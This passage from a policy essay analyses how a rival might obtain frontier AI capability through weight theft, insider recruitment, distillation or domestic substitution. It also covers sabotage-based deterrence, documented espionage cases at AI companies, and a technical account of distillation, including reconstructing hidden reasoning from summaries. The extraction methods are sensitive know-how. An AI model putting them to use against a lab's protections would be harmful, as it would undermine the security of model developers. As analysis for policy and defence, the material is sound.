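All four routes reach 80, and distillation is the cheapest at $60 million. If the lab's security spending triples the price of theft to $300 million, the rival still chooses distillation and pays the same amount.

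Now suppose that distillation can reach only 70, so it is no longer an option. The cheapest remaining route is theft, at $100 million. Tripling the price of theft to $300 million would now raise the rival's cost to $250 million, because the rival would switch to recruiting insiders.

| Distillation's ceiling | Price of theft | Price of insiders | Route the rival takes | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
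| 85 | $100 million | $250 million | Distillation | $60 million |
| 85 | $300 million | $250 million | Distillation | $60 million |
| 70 | $100 million | $250 million | Theft | $100 million |
| 70 | $300 million | $250 million | Insiders | $250 million |
| 70 | $300 million | $750 million | Theft | $300 million |
| 70 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | Domestic substitution | $900 million |

Even in the second case, the lab adds $200 million to the cost of theft but the rival's costs rise by only $150 million, because the rival switches to a cheaper method. Protecting staff as well as servers recovers some of the difference. But once theft and recruitment both cost more than $900 million, further security has no effect on this rival, because it would rather build its own model.

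The result depends heavily on the level the rival needs. If it needed 92 instead of 80, domestic substitution would fall short too, and the lab could keep raising the rival's costs by hardening its servers and staff together. The example also treats the routes as alternatives, but a rival could combine them. It might distil a model to 70 and use a recruited engineer's knowledge to reach the level it needs.

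### Moving to a weaker target

Writers on both missile defence and AI security have noticed that a strong defence redirects an attacker. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a near-perfect missile shield would give rivals a strong incentive to deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Mueller warns that a scheme that leaves parts of the AI industry exposed may have little value, since an adversary can target those parts.

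Some of those weak points are other laboratories. If three companies have models above the level the rival needs, it only has to steal from the least secure one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment on security. It also projected that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

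A company that hardens alone therefore pays the full cost and may only divert the thief to another lab. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends much stricter security for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field has to adopt it. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure so that it can be protected as a whole. In the example, such a policy would raise the price of theft at every lab, but it would do nothing about domestic substitution.

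### Four premises

The Soviet precedent carries over to a hardened lab only if four things are true, and evidence could count for or against each.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The other routes are cheaper than theft from a hardened lab | Rivals build comparable models by other routes on modest budgets | Rivals keep trying to break in after security improves |
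| They reach far enough | Models built by other routes stay close to the frontier | The gap widens as labs harden |
| The defender cannot close them cheaply | Rivals soon replace blocked accounts, suppliers or recruits | A cheap restriction cuts a rival off for good |
| The rival's institutions choose them | Money and people move to other routes after labs harden | The rival carries on with the same mix as before |

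#### Are the other routes cheaper?

The Soviet Union's indirect response to SDI was cheaper than a direct one. But an AI rival's cheap option is often theft, and hardening takes that away. The rival then moves to a route that costs at least as much as theft, and possibly much more.

A rival can avoid the hardened lab by building comparable chips and models at home, but this is the most expensive route in the example and the closest AI equivalent to the symmetric Soviet programmes of 1985. The Soviet asymmetric response is a better guide to distillation and recruitment, which can cost far less than doing the original research.

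#### Do they reach far enough?

The Soviet Union needed enough surviving warheads to devastate the United States, and that number did not grow every month. A rival in AI has to match models that keep improving, so a model that is good enough today may be obsolete next year.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader's capability grows by 3 per cent a month. A stolen copy of its best model would start level, but would fall below 80 per cent of the newest model's capability during the eighth month and to about 70 per cent after a year (1/1.03¹² ≈ 0.70). To stay above 80 per cent for two years, the rival would need four successful thefts. At $100 million each, they would cost $400 million, less than half the price of the domestic programme in the example. At the tripled price they would cost $1.2 billion, and the domestic programme would look better, although it would have running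 costs too. Hardening therefore has more effect on a rival that must steal repeatedly than on one that needs a single model.

A rival also has less to gain from theft than it first appears. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, notes that China's shortage of computing power may keep it from competing with the United States even if both have the same models.

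How capable the rival's model must be depends on what the competition is about. According to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports on official Chinese perceptions describe a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the strongest model. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly compares the competition to a marathon of spreading AI through the economy. If this view is right, a model at 70 or 80 per cent of the frontier may be enough, and hardening will have little effect. But if the first country to automate AI research pulls permanently ahead, 80 per cent may be worth very little, and the most important number in the example becomes how close to the frontier distillation can bring the rival.

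#### Can the defender close them cheaply?

The United States could not stop Soviet engineers from fitting faster engines to their missiles. An AI lab has more control over distillation, because distillation depends on a service the lab chooses to sell. The lab can refuse customers, limit what they see or keep its best model to itself.

All of these cost the lab money, because they would restrict the product that pays for its research. As with the cost-exchange ratio, the useful comparison is between the revenue the lab gives up to block the rival and the amount the rival spends to get back in. A lab that loses $100 million of honest business to block accounts that the rival can replace for $1 million will not keep blocking them for long.

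The balance may shift towards the defender. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is written mainly for a lab approaching fully automated AI research, where a growing share of a model's value comes from work inside the company rather than from serving customers. Such a lab would lose less by withholding its strongest model, and outsiders could then distil only weaker ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also considers an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder.

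#### Would the rival's institutions choose them?

In the Soviet Union, the same two ministries ran both responses. A rival's possible responses to a hardened American lab are probably divided among more organisations. Intelligence services can steal weights, companies can distil models, and government planners can fund chip factories. A company without its own hackers does what it can, without comparing the costs of theft and distillation.

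A Chinese company that distils an American model today might have done the same if every American lab had left its servers unprotected, so distillation alone is not evidence of displacement. Showing displacement would require evidence that rivals changed their behaviour after security improved. There has been little opportunity to observe such a change, because even the leading American labs reportedly still fall well short of the security needed against skilled state hackers.

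The rival's motive would also be different because a hardened lab, unlike SDI, would not make the rival's existing arsenal less effective. Mueller observes that most measures to protect an AI industry give its owner little offensive power that would make others insecure. The rival could do nothing special and accept a lag. It would feel more pressure if it believed the lab was about to produce something that could disarm it, and the argument for sabotage starts from that belief.

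### Sabotage and the anti-satellite weapon

The nearest equivalent in AI to the Soviet anti-satellite weapons is a direct attack on the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, builds a theory of deterrence around such attacks. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argues that no great power would let a rival get it alone. According to the paper, rivals would respond to any state's bid for dominance through AI with preventive sabotage, from covert interference to open attacks on data centres. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

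Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue against fortifying AI projects to the point where even a superpower could not get in. In their view, a lab that secure would be as destabilising as a perfect missile shield. They want AI projects to stay vulnerable, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to missiles.

Data centres and orbiting lasers are fairly similar as targets. Both are expensive, conspicuous and easier to damage than to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Protecting them would take a great deal of time and effort, and would reduce competitiveness.

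The comparison is weaker on what the attack would achieve. Soviet anti-satellite weapons only had to open a gap in the shield long enough to let the missiles through, whereas a saboteur has to keep an AI project down for months or years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to the last good version. The paper's author had seen players in two tabletop exercises routinely sabotage each other's AI projects, but had not yet encountered a scenario in which this halted development.

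Sabotage also doesn't improve the rival's own models, so it is worth considering only if the rival cares more about the gap between the two countries than about its own progress. For narrowing that gap, theft and sabotage are substitutes, as a reader defending MAIM argued in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Stealing the leader's weights also narrows the gap, so it is arguably a kind of maiming attack. If so, sabotage becomes relatively more attractive when a lab becomes very hard to steal from.

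But the two methods also conflict. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans develop advanced AI first and then put it to better use itself. A country following that strategy would prioritize espionage and see sabotage as counterproductive, since it would damage the source of what the country hoped to copy. The same is true of a company that relies on distillation. Soviet planners had no comparable reason to hold back, because they had no use for a working American shield.

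### Would anyone believe the threat?

Most criticism of MAIM concerns its credibility. Mazarr, Mueller and another RAND colleague argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw.

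Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly warrants an attack. Sabotage might also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so the victim must know who attacked and have weapons left. MAIM requires neither, because it threatens to disable a project before it matures. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line and expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would give a rival time to act. They add that deterrence can work without exact thresholds, as it seems to have done against attacks on the American power grid.

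Defenders of MAIM answer the objection about delay by arguing that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because a state that fears sabotage must divert resources from research to protection. This is a reasonable point, and it gives the threat a value similar to that of the unbuilt Soviet countermeasures. But it is a much smaller claim than the original one, since a leader who loses a few months to extra security has not been deterred.

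In December 2025, Delaney estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show where people disagree. The first depends on whether the advantage from AI arrives suddenly or gradually. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly, through many small steps, which would give nobody a clear moment to attack.

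### What hardening does to the saboteur

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spying to monitor a project is hard to distinguish from spying to steal its secrets. A lab that protects itself against theft will therefore also shut out a rival that only wants to know how far the lab has got, and that rival may assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a race run in secret and under heavy security to end in panic and uncontrolled escalation.

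Displacement could make this worse. If a lab's networks become nearly impossible to penetrate, a rival determined to stop it has only physical attack left, which costs more than a cyberattack and is more likely to start a war. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want labs to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. With weaker security, cyberattacks would remain effective, and a rival would be less likely to turn to missiles.

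Mazarr would still harden US AI projects. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and duplicate its own so that attacking them would not be worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry resilient enough to survive the transition whoever is ahead. The case for hardening is stronger if sabotage mainly causes delay, because spare capacity and backups can reduce a delay to almost nothing.

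However, this kind of resilience can conflict with protection against theft. A lab that keeps copies of its weights at ten sites can lose one and carry on, but a thief then has ten possible places to steal them from.

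## Would rivals recruit insiders instead of breaking in?

Every site that holds a lab's weights needs staff, and they need some access to do their jobs. Isolated networks and encryption are good at stopping outsiders but do much less against someone the lab has already let in. As hacking the servers becomes harder, paying an engineer may become the easiest way to get the weights.

Some technical measures also protect against staff, mainly by reducing how many people can reach the weights. Suppose one employee in 500 would agree to steal them. If 1,000 employees have access, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them is willing. If only 50 have access, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. A lab can't limit access to its training methods in the same way, because hundreds of researchers use them every day. Good hardening therefore probably makes insiders less useful for stealing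 weights and relatively more useful for learning methods.

### What people can take with them

Discussions of insiders often run together three different things:

- In covert recruitment, a foreign government or company persuades someone to stay at the lab and pass material out. The recruit can keep supplying it, which matters when models go out of date within months.
- A departing employee may copy files for a new employer or a start-up, often without anyone having asked. This usually happens once, and the material then ages.
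- In lawful hiring, a rival offers someone a job and the person brings only skill and memory. Disclosing a former employer's specific secrets may still be illegal, but general expertise belongs to the person who has it.

| What leaves the lab | Who could take it | What the rival needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A covert recruit or departing thief with access | Enough chips to run the model, far fewer than to train it |
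| Documents and code on training | A covert recruit or departing thief | Chips, data and engineers for its own training runs |
| Chip and data-centre designs | A covert recruit or departing thief | Factories or suppliers, and years of construction |
| Know-how | Anyone who leaves, including a lawful hire | A capable team and computing to work with |

A rival with few chips gains most from getting the weights, though it might not be able to run the model for many users. Know-how can help it do more with its chips but does not replace them. Suppose better methods keep halving the computing a model needs about every eight months, the rate the research institute Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023. A rival that has a fifth of the leader's chips and is eight months behind in methods then has about a tenth of the leader's effective computing. A recruit who closed the whole gap would raise that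 to a fifth.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved hardware designs, which are probably the hardest of these things to use. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's specialised AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The government said he transferred 1,255 documents in all, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

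While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He resigned in December 2023, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024.

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled early in the case that that foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

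On 20 August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and kept the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage convictions failed in large part because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September and October 2023, and he had finished uploading the files in April. In an earlier order, quoted by MLex, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In the August ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

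On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, received a longer sentence of 18 months for taking self-driving-car secrets in a case that involved no foreign state, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, a Chinese start-up investor called MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

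China probably did not gain much. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors answered that the documents would have let him skip large parts of the design process. Both could be true, since a blueprint can save years of design work and still be useless to someone who cannot get the chips made.

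### Cases at AI companies since 2025

In a more recent case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, in October 2026. The Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid an encrypted recorder in an executive meeting room he was not authorized to use. OpenAI staff found it about two days later. According to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), the company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

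Alfozan faces one charge, of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia.

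On 24 November a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a foreign agent, and prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

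Another dispute is between two American companies, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had admitted in writing to stealing secrets about its Grok model to take to OpenAI, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The FBI opened a criminal investigation. xAI also sued OpenAI, which had hired eight of its former employees around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

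Lin's reasoning protects ordinary recruitment. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her treating questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring and warning that any other rule could put employers at legal risk whenever they asked about previous work. A Chinese company can learn a good deal by asking an American lab's engineer the same questions in an interview.

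In a fourth case, a grand jury indicted three Iranian nationals in February 2026 for allegedly taking secrets from Google and other companies and moving some of the data to Iran. The Google material concerned phone processors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026), so the case offers little evidence about frontier models.

| Case | Material at issue | Legal position | Motive |
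|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | AI chip and data-centre designs | Convicted of theft, espionage counts thrown out, appealing | Private gain, as the judge found |
| Li, xAI | Secrets about the Grok model | Civil suit and FBI investigation | Private gain, as xAI alleges |
| Three engineers, Google and others | Phone-processor designs | Indicted for theft, conspiracy and destroying evidence | Not established |
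| Alfozan, OpenAI | Conversations in a meeting room | Charged with interception, released on bond | Not established |

No one has proved that a state directed the theft in any of the four cases. Two appear to involve private gain, based on a judge's finding in one and only an employer's allegation in the other. The motive in the remaining two is unsettled. The sample is small and probably biased, because a competent intelligence service tries to keep its recruits out of court, and a government that catches one may choose not to disclose it. The cases are also poor evidence that hardening labs makes rivals switch from breaking in to recruiting insiders. Ding copied his files in 2022 and 2023, before anyone had seriously hardened an AI lab.

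### How talent programmes reward people who return

A government can benefit from stolen technology without directing the thief, by advertising a reward and letting applicants decide what to bring. When the Department of Justice added charges against Ding, it said that Chinese talent programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space for bringing their knowledge to China. Ding applied to one in Shanghai in late 2023 and promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

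A case outside AI followed a similar pattern. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power, took turbine secrets while starting businesses in China and seeking funding from government bodies and universities there. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage (Midpage, *United States v. Zheng*, 2024). Zheng seems to have approached the state, and the case against him was stronger than the one against Ding because his search for official backing overlapped with the theft.

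Most people who join these programmes have stolen nothing. China launched the best known, Thousand Talents, in 2008, and later added a branch for younger scientists. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that this branch attracted strong researchers but, as a group, not the very best. Those who returned went on to publish more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, largely because they had bigger teams and more money. A returning scientist's value to China therefore depends heavily on the support China provides.

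The flow of AI researchers has shifted in China's favour. The think tank MacroPolo tracked authors at a leading AI conference and found that China employed 11 per cent of the top fifth, which it classed as elite, in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2022. Some of that rise comes from researchers who never left China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

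Chinese companies also hire senior people directly. ByteDance recruited Yonghui Wu from Google in 2025 to lead its AI research, and Tencent made Shunyu Yao, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist the same year. Nobody has accused either man of taking anything from his former employer. For a rival that mainly wants know-how, open hiring has an advantage over covert recruitment because the person can work full time, talk freely to colleagues and train others.

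### The Soviet collection effort

The Soviet Union's collection of Western technology was far more centralised than anything in the recent AI cases. In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the KGB directorate that ran it, began giving the directorate's papers to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. He passed on several thousand pages, and President François Mitterrand told Reagan about them that July.

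The papers described a system in which defence industry ministries requested particular documents and equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, which later asked Velikhov's group to review beam weapons, approved the requests, and the KGB, military intelligence and other agencies tried to fill them. A 1985 American government report estimated that there were about 3,500 requests a year and that collectors met roughly a third. Most of the documents they obtained were unclassified. In the early 1980s, the collected material benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year.

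Soviet officials thought the effort was worth the cost. They estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved the aviation and radar industries five years of development and 35 million rubles. The ministries that made such estimates also wrote the requests for material, so they had a reason to overstate the savings. But even if the estimates were somewhat high, the savings would still have exceeded the cost of spying and copying documents.

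Copying worked less well for computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to base its main line of computers on copies of IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The copies went into production in about 1972, after IBM had moved on to a newer range. Copying gave Soviet users a large library of existing software, but it also tied the industry to outdated designs. A rival that stole an AI lab's methods only once would face the same problem much sooner.

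The Americans could also easily sabotage the operation once they knew what the collectors wanted. Gus Weiss, a White House official who helped plan the response, later wrote that the CIA had supplied the collectors with faulty chips, turbines and factory plans. Yonas suspected that this deception operation fed Soviet fears about SDI. A rival could test stolen AI code more quickly than a turbine, though a subtle flaw in a training method might show up only after an expensive run.

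### Why documents are often not enough

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser from published designs. He found none that had succeeded with written sources alone. Every group that got a laser to work had been in contact with people who had already built one, though such contact did not always help.

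Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and still took four years after the war to test a copy. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years. But tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, since Soviet engineers also had to find uranium and build reactors to make the plutonium. In AI, the need to obtain chips may cause a similar delay.

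Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) contend that the argument has become stronger for complicated weapons. They cite China's long struggle to build good fighter engines despite extensive espionage. A modern engine depends on thousands of small choices about materials and manufacturing, spread across many teams, so no single recruit or set of drawings can supply them all.

It applies unevenly to AI. It matters little for model weights, because a copied file behaves exactly like the original on suitable hardware. Training code is an intermediate case, because it runs as written but someone has to adapt it to different chips and notice when a large run is going wrong. The data-centre designs Ding took are closest to the jet engine.

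Some recruits, however, have made a large difference. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, became joint chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2017. Two years later, SMIC was mass-producing a more advanced generation of chips. Liang was an unusually senior engineer, and SMIC already had factories and thousands of staff. A large Chinese AI company could offer an American researcher comparable facilities and staff. Tacit knowledge is therefore a better defence against newcomers than against competitors that are already close behind.

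### The price of watching everyone

Labs can vet staff, divide knowledge among them, or refuse to hire people from certain countries. Vetting people when they are hired can miss spies, as it did with Fuchs, who passed his security checks. It also can't detect a motive that develops later. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he started copying files, apparently prompted by a job offer. Continuing checks and alerts for unusual activity are more likely to catch someone whose circumstances have changed, but they require a lab to monitor thousands of honest employees to find one or two thieves.

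Dividing up knowledge limits what any one person can give away. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, wanted strict compartments, while J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos talk across groups because the work would go faster. Oppenheimer largely got his way. The bomb was ready in just over two years, but Fuchs learned much more than his job required. AI labs face a similar trade-off. Compartments work well for protecting model weights, but they do more harm when applied to research methods, because a researcher who doesn't know what colleagues have tried will repeat their failures.

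Of the three, restricting hiring by nationality would harm a lab most. In MacroPolo's 2022 figures, 38 per cent of elite AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers with the same mix, and two of them would steal. Even if both had studied in China, excluding them this way would also exclude 378 honest people. The restriction would also miss people like Levandowski, who is American, and Zheng, who was a US citizen.

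Many of the people excluded from hardened labs would work for rivals. The American government suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies and stripped him of his security clearance in 1950. It let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. Qian had helped found one of America's main rocket laboratories, so he didn't need to steal anything.

Broad suspicion can have a similar effect without any formal ban. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage, but it also charged academics over undisclosed Chinese ties. After a court acquitted one of them, the engineering professor Anming Hu, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) wrote that the case suggested the department might be taking the wrong approach to a real problem. The department ended the campaign in 2022. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300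 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and reported in 2023 that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought of leaving the country. These answers don't show that anyone left, but the researchers' publication data also showed more such scientists returning to China.

The suspicion has also come up in an AI case. In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

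Labs may protect their methods better by keeping researchers content than by screening them. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. When a researcher leaves for a Chinese company, the lab can change its passwords, but the researcher will still remember how its last model was trained.

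## How much of a model can distillation copy?

A rival that cannot break into a hardened lab or recruit its staff can still buy answers from the lab's model and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. The answers are cheap, so whether distillation can replace theft depends mainly on how much of the original model it can copy. In published experiments, distillation copies some narrow skills almost completely, broad ability only partly, and factual knowledge poorly.

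Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student.

### The original method

Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. Given a picture of a BMW, a network might assign a very low probability to "garbage truck", but a much higher one than it assigns to "carrot". A smaller "student" network trained to copy these probabilities learns which things look alike, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

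These small probabilities have little effect on training when nearly all the probability falls on one label. The Google researchers therefore flattened them with a "temperature", T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, and qᵢ is the resulting probability. Suppose a network is given a handwritten 2 and produces raw scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7, 0.25 and 0.01 per cent. At a temperature of 5 they become 68, 21 and 11 per cent, and the student can more easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

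The student then trains to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

Loss = w · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − w) · H(y, q′)

The first term compares the teacher's probabilities, p, with the student's, q, both at the high temperature. The second compares the correct label, y, with q′, the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. A high temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T². Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the second term.

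On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Trained in this way on pictures that included no 3s, the smaller network still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6 per cent of them after a correction to how readily it chose that label. The large network's probabilities for pictures of other digits had conveyed a good deal about what a 3 looks like.

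### What an outsider can see

A customer of an AI company usually sees only the text that the model writes. As *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes, closed models do not reveal their probabilities for each next word, so outsiders have to distil through text alone. The student's loss becomes:

Loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question and yₜ is the token, a word or part of a word, that the teacher wrote at position t. Training makes the student more likely to write the same tokens in the same order. With an unlimited number of answers to each question, this would teach the student as much as the full probabilities would, because each token would appear as often as its probability predicts. But a token with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only about one of every thousand answers, while the full probabilities would show it immediately. The outsider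 therefore has to buy many more answers to learn the same thing.

In practice the work has four steps:

1. Write or collect questions that call for the skill.
2. Send them to the teacher and store everything it returns.
3. Throw away failed or useless answers.
4. Fine-tune the student on the rest, which means training an already capable model a little further.

AI can do much of this work. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a small model to carry out tasks on websites. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro invent 3,000 tasks on six sites, attempt them all, and judge which attempts had succeeded. They then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the 2,322 successful attempts, which contained 16,353 steps. Its success rate on test tasks from the same sites rose from 31.0 to 41.5 per cent, matching a Qwen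 model three times its size. Gemini scored 51.2 per cent.

### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose a teacher model is asked how many seats must stay empty on a plane with 12 rows of eight seats if passengers may use only three-quarters of them. A student model that sees only the answer, 24, can imitate that number but isn't shown how to reach it. If the teacher also writes that 12 times 8 is 96 and that a quarter of 96 is 24, the student can learn each step and use it on other problems.

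*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by fine-tuning copies of a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B. Some copies were trained on reasoning from three commercial models, and another on questions and answers alone.

| Training material | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
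| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The reasoning raised scores greatly on the easier problems. Part of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since a score below 1 per cent suggests that the untrained model was not answering in the required form. On the harder problems the reasoning added between one and five percentage points, so a small student model may not be able to use a good explanation of a problem well beyond its ability.

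AI companies know that reasoning is valuable and often hide it or show only a summary. Allouah and colleagues found that student models generally learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but more than from answers alone. An outsider can also try to fill in the missing steps. In one approach Allouah and colleagues describe, a separate model learns to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers.

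### Using the teacher as a grader

A student that learns only from the teacher's successful attempts sees few of the situations that its own mistakes would create. This matters most on long tasks, where one wrong step leads to others. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* cites a 2011 result that such a student's errors can grow with the square of a task's length, but grow only in proportion to the length if the student gets corrections in the situations it reaches.

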